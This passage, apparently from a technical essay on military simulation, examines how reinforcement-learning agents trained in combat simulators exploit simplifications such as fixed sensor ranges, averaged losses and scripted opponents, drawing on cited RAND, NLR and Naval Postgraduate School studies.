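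With a fixed circle of 60 km, an agent can fly straight at the missile battery to a distance of 61 km without danger, although a real missile could already be on its way. Once the agent is inside the circle, turning away at 50 km gains it nothing, whereas in reality it might outrun the missile. The agent therefore has no reason to learn to turn away, which is one of the main ways of surviving a missile attack.

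Fixed ranges also make a small advantage in range decisive. If an aircraft's missile reaches 61 km and the battery's reaches 60 km, the aircraft can destroy the battery every time, at no risk, by firing from outside the battery's circle. An agent that chooses between weapons would accept one that is much worse in other ways to gain that extra kilometre. These are all derived exploits.

### RAND's air-defence experiments

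The most detailed evidence on agents trained with such circles comes from RAND's *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, in which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained agents to plan simplified attacks on air defences armed with surface-to-air missiles. The agents controlled strike aircraft supported by jammers, which interfere with radar, or decoys, which act as false targets.

The team needed a simulator because real missions could not provide enough data. Air forces have flown few missions against air defences compared with the millions of examples that machine learning typically uses, and virtually all of those missions succeeded, so there are hardly any failures to learn from. The US Defense Department's standard simulator for such work, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration, and Modeling (AFSIM), was too slow to supply enough training runs, so the team wrote a fast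 substitute called AFGYM.

AFGYM gives every sensor and weapon a constant range that is the same in all directions. Its agents have perfect information, and its weapons never fail. These choices make the circle around a missile site unusually easy to learn, because the agent knows where the edge is, is completely safe outside it, and always loses an aircraft that strays inside. In a real mission, the planner would be unsure of the site's position and reach, and some aircraft would survive a mistake, so the boundary would be much harder to learn from experience.

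In one set of tests, the trained agents succeeded in 96 percent of 10,000 runs, mostly by avoiding the missile site. With that many runs, the sampling error is only a few tenths of a percentage point, but every run used the same circles, so the figure measures only how well the agents did in AFGYM.

The agents also learned to use a decoy. The site took time to fire, so the strike aircraft could attack while the site was dealing with the decoy. This worked in 80 percent of runs when the aircraft started from fixed positions, but in only 18 percent when the starting positions varied. The agents had evidently learned to time the manoeuvre for one layout much better than they had learned to use a decoy in general. At least for location, this result is evidence against Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that trained algorithms should cope "fairly easily" with changes in the number and location of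 aircraft and sites.

The team also demonstrated a trained agent in AFSIM. This step was the most relevant to fidelity because AFSIM can represent sensors and weapons in more detail, but it was a single demonstration and the team reported no success rate. One successful flight shows that the software connection works, but not that the policy usually succeeds, since even a policy with an 18 percent success rate succeeds about once in five or six attempts.

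### Which behaviours depended on the sharp edge

Pilots keep away from missile sites whenever the mission allows, and this would remain sound tactics after any plausible repair to the sensor model. The sharp edge affects how close an aircraft can safely pass. An aircraft that stayed 250 km from a site with a range of 100 km would remain fairly safe under the bell-shaped curve, but one that passed at 101 km would not. The success rate of 96 percent would be the same in either case, so it doesn't measure how much of the agents' performance was an exploit.

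If the reward penalises time or fuel, every extra kilometre of detour lowers the score, so training pushes the route towards the edge of the circle. But a policy in training also takes some actions at random, so an aircraft that flies too close will sometimes enter the circle and be lost. The policy learns from these losses to keep a small margin. The size of that margin depends on how erratic the agent's actions were during training, not on how far a real radar can detect an aircraft.

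Conventional planning software leaves no such accidental margin. An exact optimizer will find the shortest way around a circle, which is a straight line that just touches it, an arc along the edge and another straight line away. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Scholl, Briggs and colleagues, 2024) reports that learned routes through air defences were typically worse than those from an optimization method, although a learned policy could respond faster to threats that appeared during the flight. In a simulator with sharp-edged threats, part of an optimizer's lead could come from flying closer to the edge, in which case the route with the better score would be the more dangerous one.

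Using a decoy is also sound in principle, since real air forces use them to draw fire. The tactic does not need a sharp range boundary, but its timing relied on the site behaving predictably and on exact knowledge of where everything was. A real crew might recognise the decoy or hold its fire. The fall from 80 to 18 percent occurred when only the starting positions changed, so it shows that the learned plan was fragile even under AFGYM's existing rules about ranges and firing. It does not test how much the plan depended on the simulator's simplifications.

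Jamming is harder to classify, because real jammers do reduce the distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft, and the agents learned to combine them with strike aircraft. In a model built from circles, however, the natural way to represent jamming is to shrink the circle. Suppose jamming cuts a site's reach from 60 km to 30 km and the strike aircraft's missile reaches 40 km. The aircraft can then fire in complete safety from anywhere between 30 and 40 km away. In a more realistic model, the two aircraft would still benefit from cooperating, but that band would not be completely safe.

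Some of the trained aircraft circled for ever and did nothing useful. This was a failure of reward or learning, not an exploit of the simulator. Suppose an agent receives +1 for a successful mission, −1 for losing the aircraft and 0 if nothing happens. Early in training it might succeed in 30 percent of its attacks and lose the aircraft in the rest, for an average of −0.4. Circling at a safe distance scores 0, so training favours circling, and the agent stops making the attacks from which it could learn to do better. This problem does not depend on modelling sensors and weapons as circles. Zhang and colleagues warn that reward functions can change behaviour drastically and unexpectedly, and advise designers to make them reflect risk and intent accurately.

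The RAND team found that reinforcement learning was prone to collapse, in which a policy that has been improving suddenly gets much worse. The team had more success with proximal policy optimization, which limits how far each round of training can change the policy. A better learning method makes an agent more reliable, but also better at finding tactics that the fixed-range circles reward.

Experimenters could measure how much the sharp edge mattered by rerunning the frozen agents on the 10,000 missions with each circle replaced by a graded curve of the same sweep width. AFGYM is fast enough that this would take little compute.

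### Softening the edge

The most direct repair is graded detection, in which the program computes a probability of detection from the distance and draws a random number. This takes little more time than checking a circle, but it makes the outcome of every battle depend partly on chance. In a deterministic model, one run is enough to compare two plans. With random detection, if two plans succeed 50 and 55 percent of the time, an experimenter needs about 800 runs of each before the difference is twice its standard error. Chance also makes it harder for a learning agent to work out which of its actions helped.

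Graded detection must also account for the length of the time step. The lateral range curve gives the chance of detection over a whole pass. If a programmer instead applies a 45 percent chance at every step, detection is 99.7 percent certain after ten steps, and halving the step length changes the result. The correct method depends on how long a favourable or unfavourable signal lasts. Forrest describes sonar models in which the signal holds steady for a random time and then jumps to a new level. If it never jumps during the pass, the chance over the pass equals the chance at the best moment, but if it jumps between every two looks, the chances accumulate.

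A designer must also choose a curve, and an optimizer can exploit the wrong choice. A route that stays 216 km from each of the four radars has a 10 percent risk under the bell-shaped curve, but a 24 percent risk under Koopman's curve, which falls off more slowly at long distances. A simulator that wrongly used the bell-shaped curve would again err in the agent's favour, though by far less than one that used the cookie-cutter. Better data would help, but it is scarce. The U.S. Coast Guard notes that search planners used Koopman's curve for about fifty years although its assumptions rarely held, and that the curve tends to be too optimistic in poor conditions or for small objects.

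A repair that needs less computation is to keep the circle but draw each sensor's radius at random once, at the start of each battle. The chance of detection at distance x is then the chance that the radius exceeds x, so a suitable distribution of radii reproduces any detection curve that starts at 1 and falls steadily, including the bell-shaped one. The average radius is still half the sweep width, or 100 km in the example. The main pitfall is letting the agent observe the radius, because it will then fly just outside the circle. Another is using one draw for all four radars when their errors are independent, which lowers the risk of detection on the route at 101 km from 91 percent to 45 percent. Search planners have a version of the same problem, and *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width* works out where to look when a sensor's sweep width is fixed but unknown in advance.

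A third repair makes the range depend on aspect, the angle from which the radar sees the aircraft. AGI notes that the reflections of real targets differ widely with this angle. Because of the fourth-power rule, a radar can detect an aircraft that reflects ten times as much from the side as from the nose at 1.8 times the distance when it is side-on. This matters especially for routes that skirt a radar, because an aircraft flying past in a straight line is side-on to the radar at the closest point. The program can quickly look up the reflection in a table of angles, but someone has to measure the values for each aircraft, and air forces have good reason to keep them secret.

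Terrain can hide an aircraft completely, but modelling it usually slows the simulation more than any other addition to the circle model. A line of sight 100 km long crosses about 1,000 terrain cells, each 100 metres wide. With 30 aircraft and 30 missile sites, the circle model compares 900 distances in each step. Adding terrain at these distances requires about 900,000 ground-height checks per step, unless the designer has worked out the visible areas in advance.

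Gathering data and preparing a detailed detection model can be as much of a burden as running it. Perri (1977), in *Multisensor Target Acquisition Model Comparison*, reviewed four detection models for the US Army. Modellers at the time commonly assumed that a side detected a fixed percentage of each type of target at a given distance from the front. The more detailed models calculated probabilities from properties such as contrast, weather and terrain, then drew random numbers. Perri thought they needed too much computing to run many times. Preparing one of them for three days of action by a single brigade also took about two weeks of one person's time. He recommended building on a model that used look-up tables, partly because the data and resources for it were obtainable. Advances in computing have since made repeated runs much easier, but a modeller still needs measurements for every sensor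 and target.

Zhang and colleagues recommend balancing a simulator's speed against how well its results carry over to the real world, and say that the computing needed to simulate dozens of aircraft against dozens of missile sites remains unclear. One compromise is to train in a fast simulator and finish in a slower one. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (Strand, Gorton and colleagues, 2023) describes a Norwegian system designed to allow this. Its basic simulator leaves out gravity and air pressure to save time, but keeps each aircraft's true position separate from what other aircraft perceive through their sensors. Users can replace the basic simulator with a more detailed one without rebuilding the agent. In the published trial, an agent only learned to fly one aircraft in formation with another at a constant height, with no enemy radar to avoid. Whether a second stage of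 training would stop an agent from flying along the edge therefore remains untested. That stage would have to be long enough for the agent to lose some aircraft at distances that were safe in the first simulator.

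## Losses computed as averages

A simulator can compute losses deterministically, subtracting 0.3 of a tank per shot, or stochastically, giving each shot a 30% chance of destroying a whole tank. Over thousands of shots, both methods remove about the same number of tanks. They can still rank plans differently, because a plan's success often depends on whether a particular tank is dead when the infantry drives past it.

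### The square law

The best-known averaged model dates from 1916, when the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for a battle between two forces. For aimed fire, let A and B be the numbers still fighting on each side. Let a be the number of enemies that one member of side A destroys per minute, and b the same for side B. Then

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Each side loses people at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time:

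dA/dB = bB / (aA), so aA dA = bB dB

Integrating from the start of the battle, when the numbers are A₀ and B₀, gives the square law:

a(A₀² − A²) = b(B₀² − B²)

A side's strength is therefore the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of its numbers, so doubling its numbers increases its strength as much as making every weapon four times as deadly.

Suppose 100 soldiers fight 80 with equal weapons, so that a and b cancel. When the smaller side reaches zero, the larger has √(100² − 80²) = 60 survivors. It has lost 40 and killed 80. (The calculation has the 80 fight to the last soldier, which few real units do.)

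Two equal forces of 100 would destroy each other completely. But if one side arrives as two groups of 50, one after the other, the undivided side has √(100² − 50²) ≈ 87 soldiers left after the first fight and √(7,500 − 50²) ≈ 71 after the second.

### Concentration at no cost

Real commanders try to bring their whole force against part of the enemy's, so an agent that learns to do this from the square law has learned something true. But the equations overstate the gain, because they assume that all 100 soldiers fire at the first group from the first moment, switch to another target as soon as theirs falls, and never block a neighbour's line of fire.

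Suppose instead that the ground has room for only 50 of the 100 soldiers to fire at a time. The enemy group then shrinks at a constant rate, and the larger force loses 50² / (2 × 50) = 25 soldiers while destroying it. Two such fights leave 50 survivors instead of 71. The figure of 71 also depends on the second group staying away until the first is destroyed. If everyone can fire but the second group arrives when the first is down to 25, 50 soldiers again survive.

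Whether massing a force helps depends on the type of fire. Shells that land at random over an area hit more people when more people are there, so each side's losses are proportional to A × B, the product of the two sides' sizes. The squared terms in the aimed-fire result then disappear. With equal weapons, each side loses one soldier for every enemy killed, so 100 soldiers who fight two groups of 50 in turn have nobody left. An agent trained with the aimed-fire equations would mass its force in an artillery duel, where massing gives no advantage.

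These are derived exploits, and a designer can reduce them by making a and b depend on crowding and distance. Changing a and b doesn't fix the averaging itself, which is a separate fault.

### Five against four

By the square law, five soldiers beat four every time and have √(25 − 16) = 3 left. In the matching stochastic model, everyone still standing is equally likely to score the next kill. If m soldiers face n, the next casualty is on the side with n soldiers with probability m / (m + n). The chance P(m, n) that the side with m soldiers wins is therefore

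P(m, n) = [m × P(m, n − 1) + n × P(m − 1, n)] / (m + n)

where P(m, 0) = 1 and P(0, n) = 0. Working up from one against one gives P(5, 4) = 0.715. The five lose more than a quarter of their battles, and when they lose, the four have an average of 2.7 soldiers left.

The deterministic answer of three survivors is not a bad average. Counting each lost battle as zero, the five have 2.6 survivors on average in the stochastic model. But no single run of the deterministic model ever shows a defeat. How much this matters depends on the size of the battle:

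| Battle | Survivors by the square law | Chance that the larger side wins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 against 4 | 3 | 72% |
| 10 against 8 | 6 | 79% |
| 50 against 40 | 30 | 97% |
| 100 against 80 | 60 | more than 99% |

In a large battle, good and bad luck mostly cancel, so averaging is a fair approximation. The figures in the last two rows still understate the uncertainty of real war, because their calculation assumes that every kill is independent. Fog over the battlefield or the loss of a headquarters affects a whole force at once, and adding soldiers doesn't cancel that kind of luck.

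Averages are most misleading when there are few units, as in a fight between aircraft or an attack on one missile site. They also leave out the weaker side's chance of winning. Four soldiers who attack five always lose in the deterministic model, so an agent trained on it has no reason to attack. When the model includes chance, the four win 28 percent of the time, so attacking might be the best option for a force that will lose if it waits.

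### Why an optimizer drops its reserves

Suppose an attacker must destroy two missile launchers before a convoy can pass. The attacker fires two shots at each launcher, and each shot has a kill probability of 0.5. A simple averaged model computes 4 × 0.5 = 2 launchers destroyed, so in the model the convoy can pass.

Each launcher actually has a 25 percent chance of surviving both shots fired at it. The chance that both launchers are destroyed is therefore 0.75² ≈ 56 percent, while one survives 38 percent of the time and both survive 6 percent of the time. A plan that requires destroying both launchers at each of four places in turn works 0.5625⁴ ≈ 10 percent of the time, but it works every time in the averaged model.

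The model contains two errors. First, it counts hits on launchers that were already destroyed, so it gives an average of 2 launchers destroyed when the true average is 1.5. A designer can fix this by using the formula for repeated shots, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The second error remains after that fix, because the model still calculates what happens next from the average. If X is the number of launchers destroyed and f(X) is the result for the convoy, the model computes f(average of X), but the user needs the average of f(X). The two agree only if the result changes in proportion to X, and the convoy's losses do not.

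The error makes reserve missiles look useless. Suppose the attacker fires one shot at each launcher, checks the results and sends the other two shots where they are still needed. The chance of destroying both launchers rises from 56 to 69 percent with the same four missiles. With eight missiles available at each place, the chance is 96 percent at one place and 87 percent at all four. In the simple averaged model, checking and extra missiles make no difference, because the model has already counted both launchers as destroyed.

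If the reward includes any penalty for using missiles or time, training removes these precautions. The policy then fires exactly the number of missiles needed on average, holds none in reserve, and relies on sequences of steps that all have to succeed. It never encounters a failed step in training, so it hasn't learned what to do when a launcher survives in a more realistic simulator.

### Training with and without chance

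Boron and Darken (2020), in *Developing Combat Behavior through Reinforcement Learning in Wargames and Simulations*, trained a small group of attacking units against defenders that stayed in place. They used deterministic and stochastic versions of Lanchester combat. Ballard (2022), in *Training Intelligent Red Team Agents Via Reinforcement Deep Learning*, built on their code and gives the rules. Each unit starts with a strength of 150, roughly a company. In the deterministic version, an attack removes

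damage = 0.1 × attacker's current strength

so the first attack removes 15. The stochastic version multiplies this by a random number between 0 and 1.

The deterministic rule applies the square law in small steps, which strongly rewards arriving together. If two companies of strength 150 attack an equal defender at the same time, they finish with a combined strength of about 260. If they attack one after the other, the first company and the defender destroy each other, and only the second company's 150 remains. Defenders that never move make this timing easy to learn. Cannon and Goericke (2021), in *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning*, credit Boron with showing that neural networks can solve simple scenarios like these. They add that his scenarios had at most five units and that his type of network did not suit changing start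 positions or a changing enemy.

The stochastic rule adds less randomness than its name suggests. An attacker at full strength needs about 21 attacks to destroy a company, give or take three, because the random differences in damage largely average out over that many attacks. If each attack instead had a one-in-twenty chance of destroying the whole company, it would take 20 attacks on average, give or take about 19. An agent trained with the stochastic rule therefore sees little variation in outcomes and has little need for a reserve. The random number also halves the average damage, from 15 to 7.5 for a full-strength attacker, so comparing the stochastic rule with the non-random one mixes the effect of chance with the effect of weaker weapons.

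Ballard compared the combat rules in a larger experiment. A blue team first learned to beat a stationary red team. Red then learned to beat that blue team. The two sides then fought 100 battles in which blue made some of its moves at random. Across 304 training runs with teams of two or five units, the choice of combat rule had no significant effect on how long red took to train (p = 0.61).

That result is weak evidence about whether chance makes a task harder to learn, because training time measured how long the computer ran, not how soon red learned to win. Every run had a fixed number of policy updates, either 50 or 250, which largely determined the training time (correlations of 0.94 to 0.97). In 180 of the 304 runs, red won none of its 100 final battles, so many of the agents had no winning tactics to compare. An experimenter could test whether chance changes behaviour by giving both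 rules the same average damage and counting how often the trained agents hold a unit back or attack with more than the minimum force.

### Rewards and the probability of kill

Chance in a simulator also complicates learning, because a good shot can miss and a bad one can hit. Researchers at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR had been training simulated fighters with rewards that ignored chance. In *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*, Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2015) tested a reward that accounted for it.

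Two fighters learned to defeat a single scripted opponent. The aircraft were modelled on the F-16, and each carried four missiles. The learning method, dynamic scripting, builds each policy from ready-made rules, such as one that fires at an enemy within 80 km. After each fight it raises or lowers the weights of the rules it used, and the weights determine how likely each rule is to appear in the next script. A missile that had flown d kilometres had a probability of kill of

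Pk = (80 − d) / 80

A shot that flies 40 km therefore hits half the time, and one that flies 60 km hits a quarter of the time. If the agent tries each once and receives 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, the shorter shot scores higher in only 37.5 percent of such comparisons. Half are ties, and the longer shot scores higher in the remaining 12.5 percent. Repeating every fight many times would average out the luck but take far more computing.

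The new reward paid for the quality of the shot. For the n-th missile to reach its target, the aircraft that fired it received

r(n) = Pk(n) × (1 − sum of all earlier rewards)

The reward for each missile is its probability of kill multiplied by the chance that no earlier missile, from either side, has hit anything. If the first missile has a probability of kill of 0.1 and the second 0.8, the rewards are 0.1 and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Since the first hit wins the fight, each reward is the chance that this missile decides it, and a team's total is its chance of winning given the shots both sides took. For two missiles with a probability of kill of 0.5 each, the rewards total 0.75, whereas adding the probabilities would give 1.

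The NLR reward also uses an average, but it computes f(X) before averaging. It equals the average reward that the old win-or-lose scheme would have given for the same missiles, which removes the luck of each hit or miss. Using it made the simulation slightly less realistic, because missiles had to leave their targets unharmed for the later rewards to be collected. Aircraft that would probably have been shot down therefore kept flying and firing.

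The team compared the new reward with two others over 150 training runs against each of four opposing tactics. The first alternative gave 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The second gave three-quarters of its weight to winning and the rest to the use of time and missiles. Once performance had levelled off, agents with the new reward did 10.9 to 15 percent better than agents rewarded only for winning, and 10 to 19.4 percent better than agents with the mixed reward. The largest improvement during training was against an opponent that tried to evade missiles, where the win rate rose from about 30 to over 70 percent.

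Toubman (2020), in *Calculated Moves*, repeated the experiment with a different probability-of-kill curve. Agents rewarded for their shots won 71.5 percent of fights, compared with 63.5 percent for those rewarded only for winning and 62.5 percent for those with the mixed reward. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, so the hand-made additions for time and missiles had no detectable benefit.

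These figures are evidence of how well the agents learned, and only indirectly of how they fought. Toubman and colleagues credit the new reward with letting the agents "keep gradually improving their shots" against the evading opponent, which fits the rise in wins. But which shots are better depends on the probability-of-kill curve. In the first experiment, a missile that flew 50 km hit 37.5 percent of the time, and every kilometre closer improved its chances. In the second, every missile that reached its target within 50 km destroyed it, and beyond that the probability of kill fell, from 0.9 at 63 km to 0.1 at 71 km. An agent would have good reason to close in under the first curve, but no reason to go nearer than 50 km under the second. Because the reward teaches the agent to rely on the simulator's probabilities, any error in them directly affects its tactics.

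### Averages in simulators without Lanchester's equations

Defence simulators moved on from the square law long ago, which is a serious objection to giving it so much attention. In *Combat Modeling Issues*, an appendix to a National Academies volume from the 1990s, Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver call Lanchester equations "largely irrelevant" to the US Defense Department's modelling. They mean equations whose coefficients, a and b, stay constant throughout the battle. The department used computer simulations in which losses also depended on terrain, the defender's preparations, exposed flanks and strategy. Davis and colleagues expected the equations to survive mainly in classrooms and theoretical papers, and the Naval Postgraduate School's *OS4655 Introduction to Joint Combat Modeling* still covers them.

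They also reject the common criticism that the equations hold only for identical, motionless soldiers under perfect control. They point out that the gas law does not depend on gas molecules being billiard balls that bounce between walls, although teachers often derive it that way. Similarly, the square law could describe total losses well even though real soldiers never shift their fire instantly.

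This defence works for an analyst who studies battles fought in the usual way, but an optimizer changes how the battle is fought. Suppose a designer estimates a and b from battles with normal spacing between tanks, and an agent then packs ten times as many tanks into one valley. We have no reason to expect the estimates to hold there, just as the gas law fails at high enough pressure.

The same appendix shows that some large simulations still averaged losses within a single time step, using a Lanchester equation for close combat with coefficients that changed with the situation. Such coefficients can give concentrating forces a drawback, but they don't reintroduce chance, so five against four on a given piece of ground still ends the same way every time. Davis and colleagues describe the department's higher-level models as "almost exclusively deterministic" and count this among their major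 problems.

They say this was partly because random outcomes had needed too much computing. They also think it reasonable to assume that many small events, such as ambushes and withdrawals, average out over a whole theatre of war, which agrees with the bottom rows of the table above. But they say that nobody knew when this assumption held, and that it clearly fails when one side can consistently exploit an advantage in range. Agents benefit from finding such an advantage, so their search leads towards the battles for which averaging is least reliable.

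In at least one defence study, the Deep-Attack Weapons-Mix Study, the Institute for Defense Analyses used a linear program to assign long-range weapons in TACWAR, a large theatre campaign model. A linear program finds the best plan when costs and benefits add together. If the plan must average two kills, and each shot costs money and averages 0.5 kills, the program buys exactly four shots, with no margin in case more miss than average. It would take a rerun with random outcomes to tell whether this study's plan was fragile in that way.

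Smaller and newer simulators vary in whether they use chance. NLR's simulator drew a random number for each missile. *Application of Reinforcement Learning to Air-to-Air Fighter Tactics* (Bromley, 2024) reports that the Joint Air-to-Air Model, which the US military uses to develop tactics for older fighters such as the F-16, runs deterministic simulations. A deterministic model can avoid removing fractions of an aircraft by having a missile always hit under certain conditions, but a real missile could hit or miss under those same conditions.

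The AlphaDogfight Trials used averaged damage without a Lanchester equation. The simulator drained a target's health continuously while it was in the gun cone, at a rate that depended on distance, instead of simulating shells that each hit or miss. Falco won by dealing this damage during head-on passes, which is the closest known case to an observed exploit of averaged losses. Nobody has rerun the fights with individual shells, so it is unknown how much Falco's wins depended on the averaging.

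### Putting chance back

The usual fix is to draw a random number for each shot and remove whole units, which requires extra runs and training, as random detection does. Each draw must also decide an event as large as the real one. Multiplying each small loss by a random number makes a model stochastic but may leave it nearly as predictable as before, as in the rule that Ballard used.

Averages mislead most in small fights, but there a designer can keep the speed of a deterministic model by computing the probability of every outcome. A table of P(m, n) needs 30 entries to cover every stage of a fight between five units and four, and 8,181 for 100 against 80. The table grows very quickly when a battle has several types of unit. Ten types with up to 20 units of each have about 17 trillion combinations, so a large mixed battle needs random draws.

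An experimenter can use either method to test whether a frozen policy depends on averages. In the launcher example, the chance of success would fall from 100 percent to 10 percent for a policy that fires four shots at each of four places, but only to 87 percent for a plan that keeps eight missiles for each place and checks after every shot.

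## Outcomes and opponents that repeat exactly

A simulator can produce accurate averages and still play out the same battle every time. Randomizing each shot's result usually prevents this, but only if the random numbers change between battles. Even then, the enemy may follow a fixed script. Exact repetition is a separate fidelity gap because it lets an agent succeed without observing the battlefield.

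Suppose that every battle starts from the same position, the simulator is deterministic and the enemy makes no random choices. Take the best policy that any agent could learn, run it once and write down its actions. Replaying that list blindly earns exactly the same score, so in this simulator

best score of any policy = best score of any fixed list of actions

In a real battle, a commander who sees that a launcher has survived can fire again, so adapting to what happens works better than following a fixed plan. A simulator in which outcomes and opponents repeat exactly gives scouting, checking and contingency plans no value, even if its sensors are realistic.

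A memorised plan can be hard to recognise, because a neural network that receives the positions of all units may seem to respond to them even when it is following a fixed list of actions. If each set of positions occurs at only one moment of the battle, the network can use it to find the next action in the list.

### Memorised play in Atari games

Researchers met this problem in Atari video games, which became a standard test for learning agents in the 2010s. The original console had no source of random numbers, so the same joystick moves from the same start produced the same game. In 2018, Marlos Machado, Marc Bellemare and colleagues published tests of a program called the Brute, written to exploit this. It recorded which sequences of moves had scored well, extended the best ones and ignored the picture on the screen. Its scores were competitive with those of some agents that used the picture.

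The team then added "sticky actions", which gave the game a 25 percent chance at each step of ignoring the new move and repeating the previous one. The Brute's scores collapsed. If a memorised plan needs 20 changes of move at exact moments, the chance that all happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. A player who watches the screen can correct a late move at the next step.

An earlier remedy was to start each game with a random number of steps, up to 30, without joystick input. This gives an agent about 30 games to memorise instead of one, and each is still deterministic after the opening.

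A fixed random seed causes the same trouble in a stochastic combat simulator. The seed is the starting number for the formula that generates the simulator's "random" numbers. With the same seed, the tenth number drawn is the same in every battle. If the tenth draw produces a miss and the eleventh a hit, an agent can learn to take a less important shot first so that its important missile gets the eleventh draw. This is a derived exploit. Reusing seeds is useful when analysts compare two plans, because it removes some of the luck from the comparison. But training needs a new seed for every battle, and the final test needs seeds that the agent has not encountered.

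### When extra troops lose the battle

Determinism can also make the score change erratically as a plan changes. Military analysts knew that combat models were sometimes non-monotonic, meaning that extra strength gave a side a worse result. In the RAND report *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991) traced one cause to a common feature of such models, reinforcement decisions based on the state of the battle.

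Vinyard (2001), in *Reducing Non-Monotonicities in Combat Models*, sets out their model in full. Blue has the smaller and more effective force. If B and R are the numbers fighting at step n, the numbers one step later are

Bₙ₊₁ = Bₙ − Rₙ/2048

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ − Bₙ/512

This is Lanchester's square law in small steps, with each Blue soldier four times as deadly as a Red one. Each side also has five reserve blocks of 300 soldiers, which arrive 70 steps after it calls for them. Fixed thresholds control the decisions:

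| Decision | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Call a reserve block | R/B is 4 or more, or Blue is below 80% of its starting strength | R/B is 2.5 or less, or Red is below 80% of its starting strength |
| Withdraw and lose | R/B is 10 or more, or Blue is below 70% | R/B is 1.5 or less, or Red is below 70% |

Suppose Blue starts with 320 soldiers, and each side checks its thresholds before taking losses at each step and can have only one pending request for reserves at a time.

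If Red starts with 800, the ratio is exactly 2.5, so Red calls a block of reserves at once. The block arrives at step 70 and brings Red up to 1,058. Blue drops below 256, its 80 percent mark, at step 144 and calls its own reserves, due at step 214. By now Blue is losing about half a soldier per step. It falls below 224, its 70 percent mark, at step 210 and withdraws four steps before its reserves arrive, so Red wins.

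If Red starts with 801 soldiers, the ratio is slightly above 2.5 and Red does not call its reserves. Blue loses soldiers more slowly, calls its reserves at step 175 and still has 232 soldiers when they arrive at step 245. Blue then has 532 soldiers against Red's 669. The ratio has fallen to 1.26, so Red withdraws without using any of its 1,500 reserves.

One extra soldier makes Red lose the battle, and Red loses in the same way with any force of 801 to 900 soldiers. Killing one Blue soldier beforehand would also make Red lose, since 800 is more than 2.5 times 319.

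Longer battles contain more of these decisions, and each can turn a tiny difference into one of 300 soldiers. Dewar and his co-authors relate the result to mathematical chaos, in which small differences at the start grow until the outcome is unpredictable in practice. Vinyard reports that with 450 Blue soldiers, the winner changes many times as Red's starting force rises from 700 to 1,800. With 900 Blue soldiers, the winner changes only once, at about 2,800 Red soldiers.

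Nothing in this model penalizes an optimizer for choosing a plan in the unstable region. If the reward function penalizes each soldier sent, the best plan is the smallest force that wins, and the next smaller force loses by definition. A careful planner would normally add some troops as a safety margin, but in this model adding troops can also turn a win into a loss. Sending 800 works every time in the simulator, but it would work only about half the time if Red's true strength could be anything from 760 to 840.

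The problem also affects how armed forces use these models. Few modellers claim to predict who will win a war, but many claim to show which of two forces is better. The journal version of the RAND study, *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), points out that even this weaker claim holds only if the model is monotonic, meaning that more combat power never leads to a worse outcome.

### How far randomness helps

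Vinyard reviews the argument that followed. In 1993 an analyst named Louer recalled that an Army model had shown the same problem in 1971, and said that varying the inputs and drawing the decision thresholds at random had dealt with it. Allen, Gillogly and Dewar replied with an example in which random thresholds made the behaviour worse. Cooper objected that the thresholds in that example could not affect the result because other rules always took effect first.

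Cooper also proposed letting each side count its reserves when deciding whether to withdraw, and this made the reversals disappear. In the example above, Blue would no longer give up with 300 soldiers four steps away, nor would Red with 1,500 waiting. Huber and Tolk found that decision rules tied to the unit's mission also largely removed the effect. On this view, the absurd results came from poor decision rules, and adding chance only hid the problem.

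Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, showed that the effect of randomness depends on where a modeller adds it and how much. Vinyard tested this with about ten billion model runs. He first mapped the outcomes for pairs of matching inputs, such as the two sides' starting forces, while varying the other inputs. Of 144 maps, 78 contained regions where extra capability made a side's outcome worse. He then made different combinations of inputs random and measured these reversals with an index he devised. Making the attrition rates random cut the index by an average of four orders of magnitude, but some other combinations raised it by two.

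Vinyard drew the attrition rates from a normal distribution and the other inputs from a range within 5 percent of their usual values. Randomizing the attrition rates may therefore have helped more because of the amount of randomness added rather than their role in the model, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also covers only one small model. According to Vinyard, analysts who found reversals in a large Army model called Vector-in-Command saw no obvious way to tell in advance which inputs to vary, or by how much.

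Randomness helps a learning agent even where the rules stay wrong. The 800-soldier plan falls from certain victory to about even odds, so the agent has a reason to look for a plan that works across a range of conditions. It may still learn to rely on an enemy who withdraws with his reserves unused, since that happens often enough to be worth planning for. Real battles may be chaotic too, as Dewar and his co-authors allowed, but a commander can't replay one until he finds the one force size that wins.

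### Learning the enemy's script

The same fidelity gap appears in the behaviour of a scripted opponent, a simulated enemy that follows fixed rules and does not learn. Even if the results of shots are random, the enemy makes the same decision whenever the same condition arises.

Suppose six scripted tanks defend a hill, and all six charge whenever an attacker comes within 2 km. An agent with four tanks starts by moving almost at random. In a few battles, one of its tanks strays within 2 km while the others happen to be behind a ridge. The defenders charge past the ridge, and the hidden tanks hit them from the side. The agent scores above average in these battles, so training makes the actions that led to them more likely. Over thousands of battles, it learns to send one tank to 1.9 km and keep the other three behind the ridge. Because the charge always follows the same route, the agent can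 also learn where to aim before the enemy appears. It doesn't need to be told the rule or to represent it, only to learn that driving to 1.9 km raises its score.

Luring an enemy into an ambush is sound tactics, so the use of bait does not make the plan an exploit. The question is how often a real enemy would take it. Suppose the ambush wins 95 percent of the time if the defenders charge and 10 percent if they stay put, while an ordinary attack wins 50 percent. If q is the chance that they charge, the ambush is better when

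0.95q + 0.10(1 − q) > 0.50

which means that q must exceed 0.47. The script sets q to 1. Training gives the agent no evidence about the true value, and a defender who has fallen for the trick once will probably lower it.

The decoy attack that RAND's air-defence agents learned relied on a predictable opponent in the same way.

Varying the starting positions is the easiest defence against a memorised plan, but it doesn't change what triggers the scripted opponent's actions. It also takes more training. Cannon and Goericke evaluated their agents for two-against-two unit battles after 2 million training steps with fixed starting positions, and after 3 million with several possible starts.

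### A red team trained against one blue team

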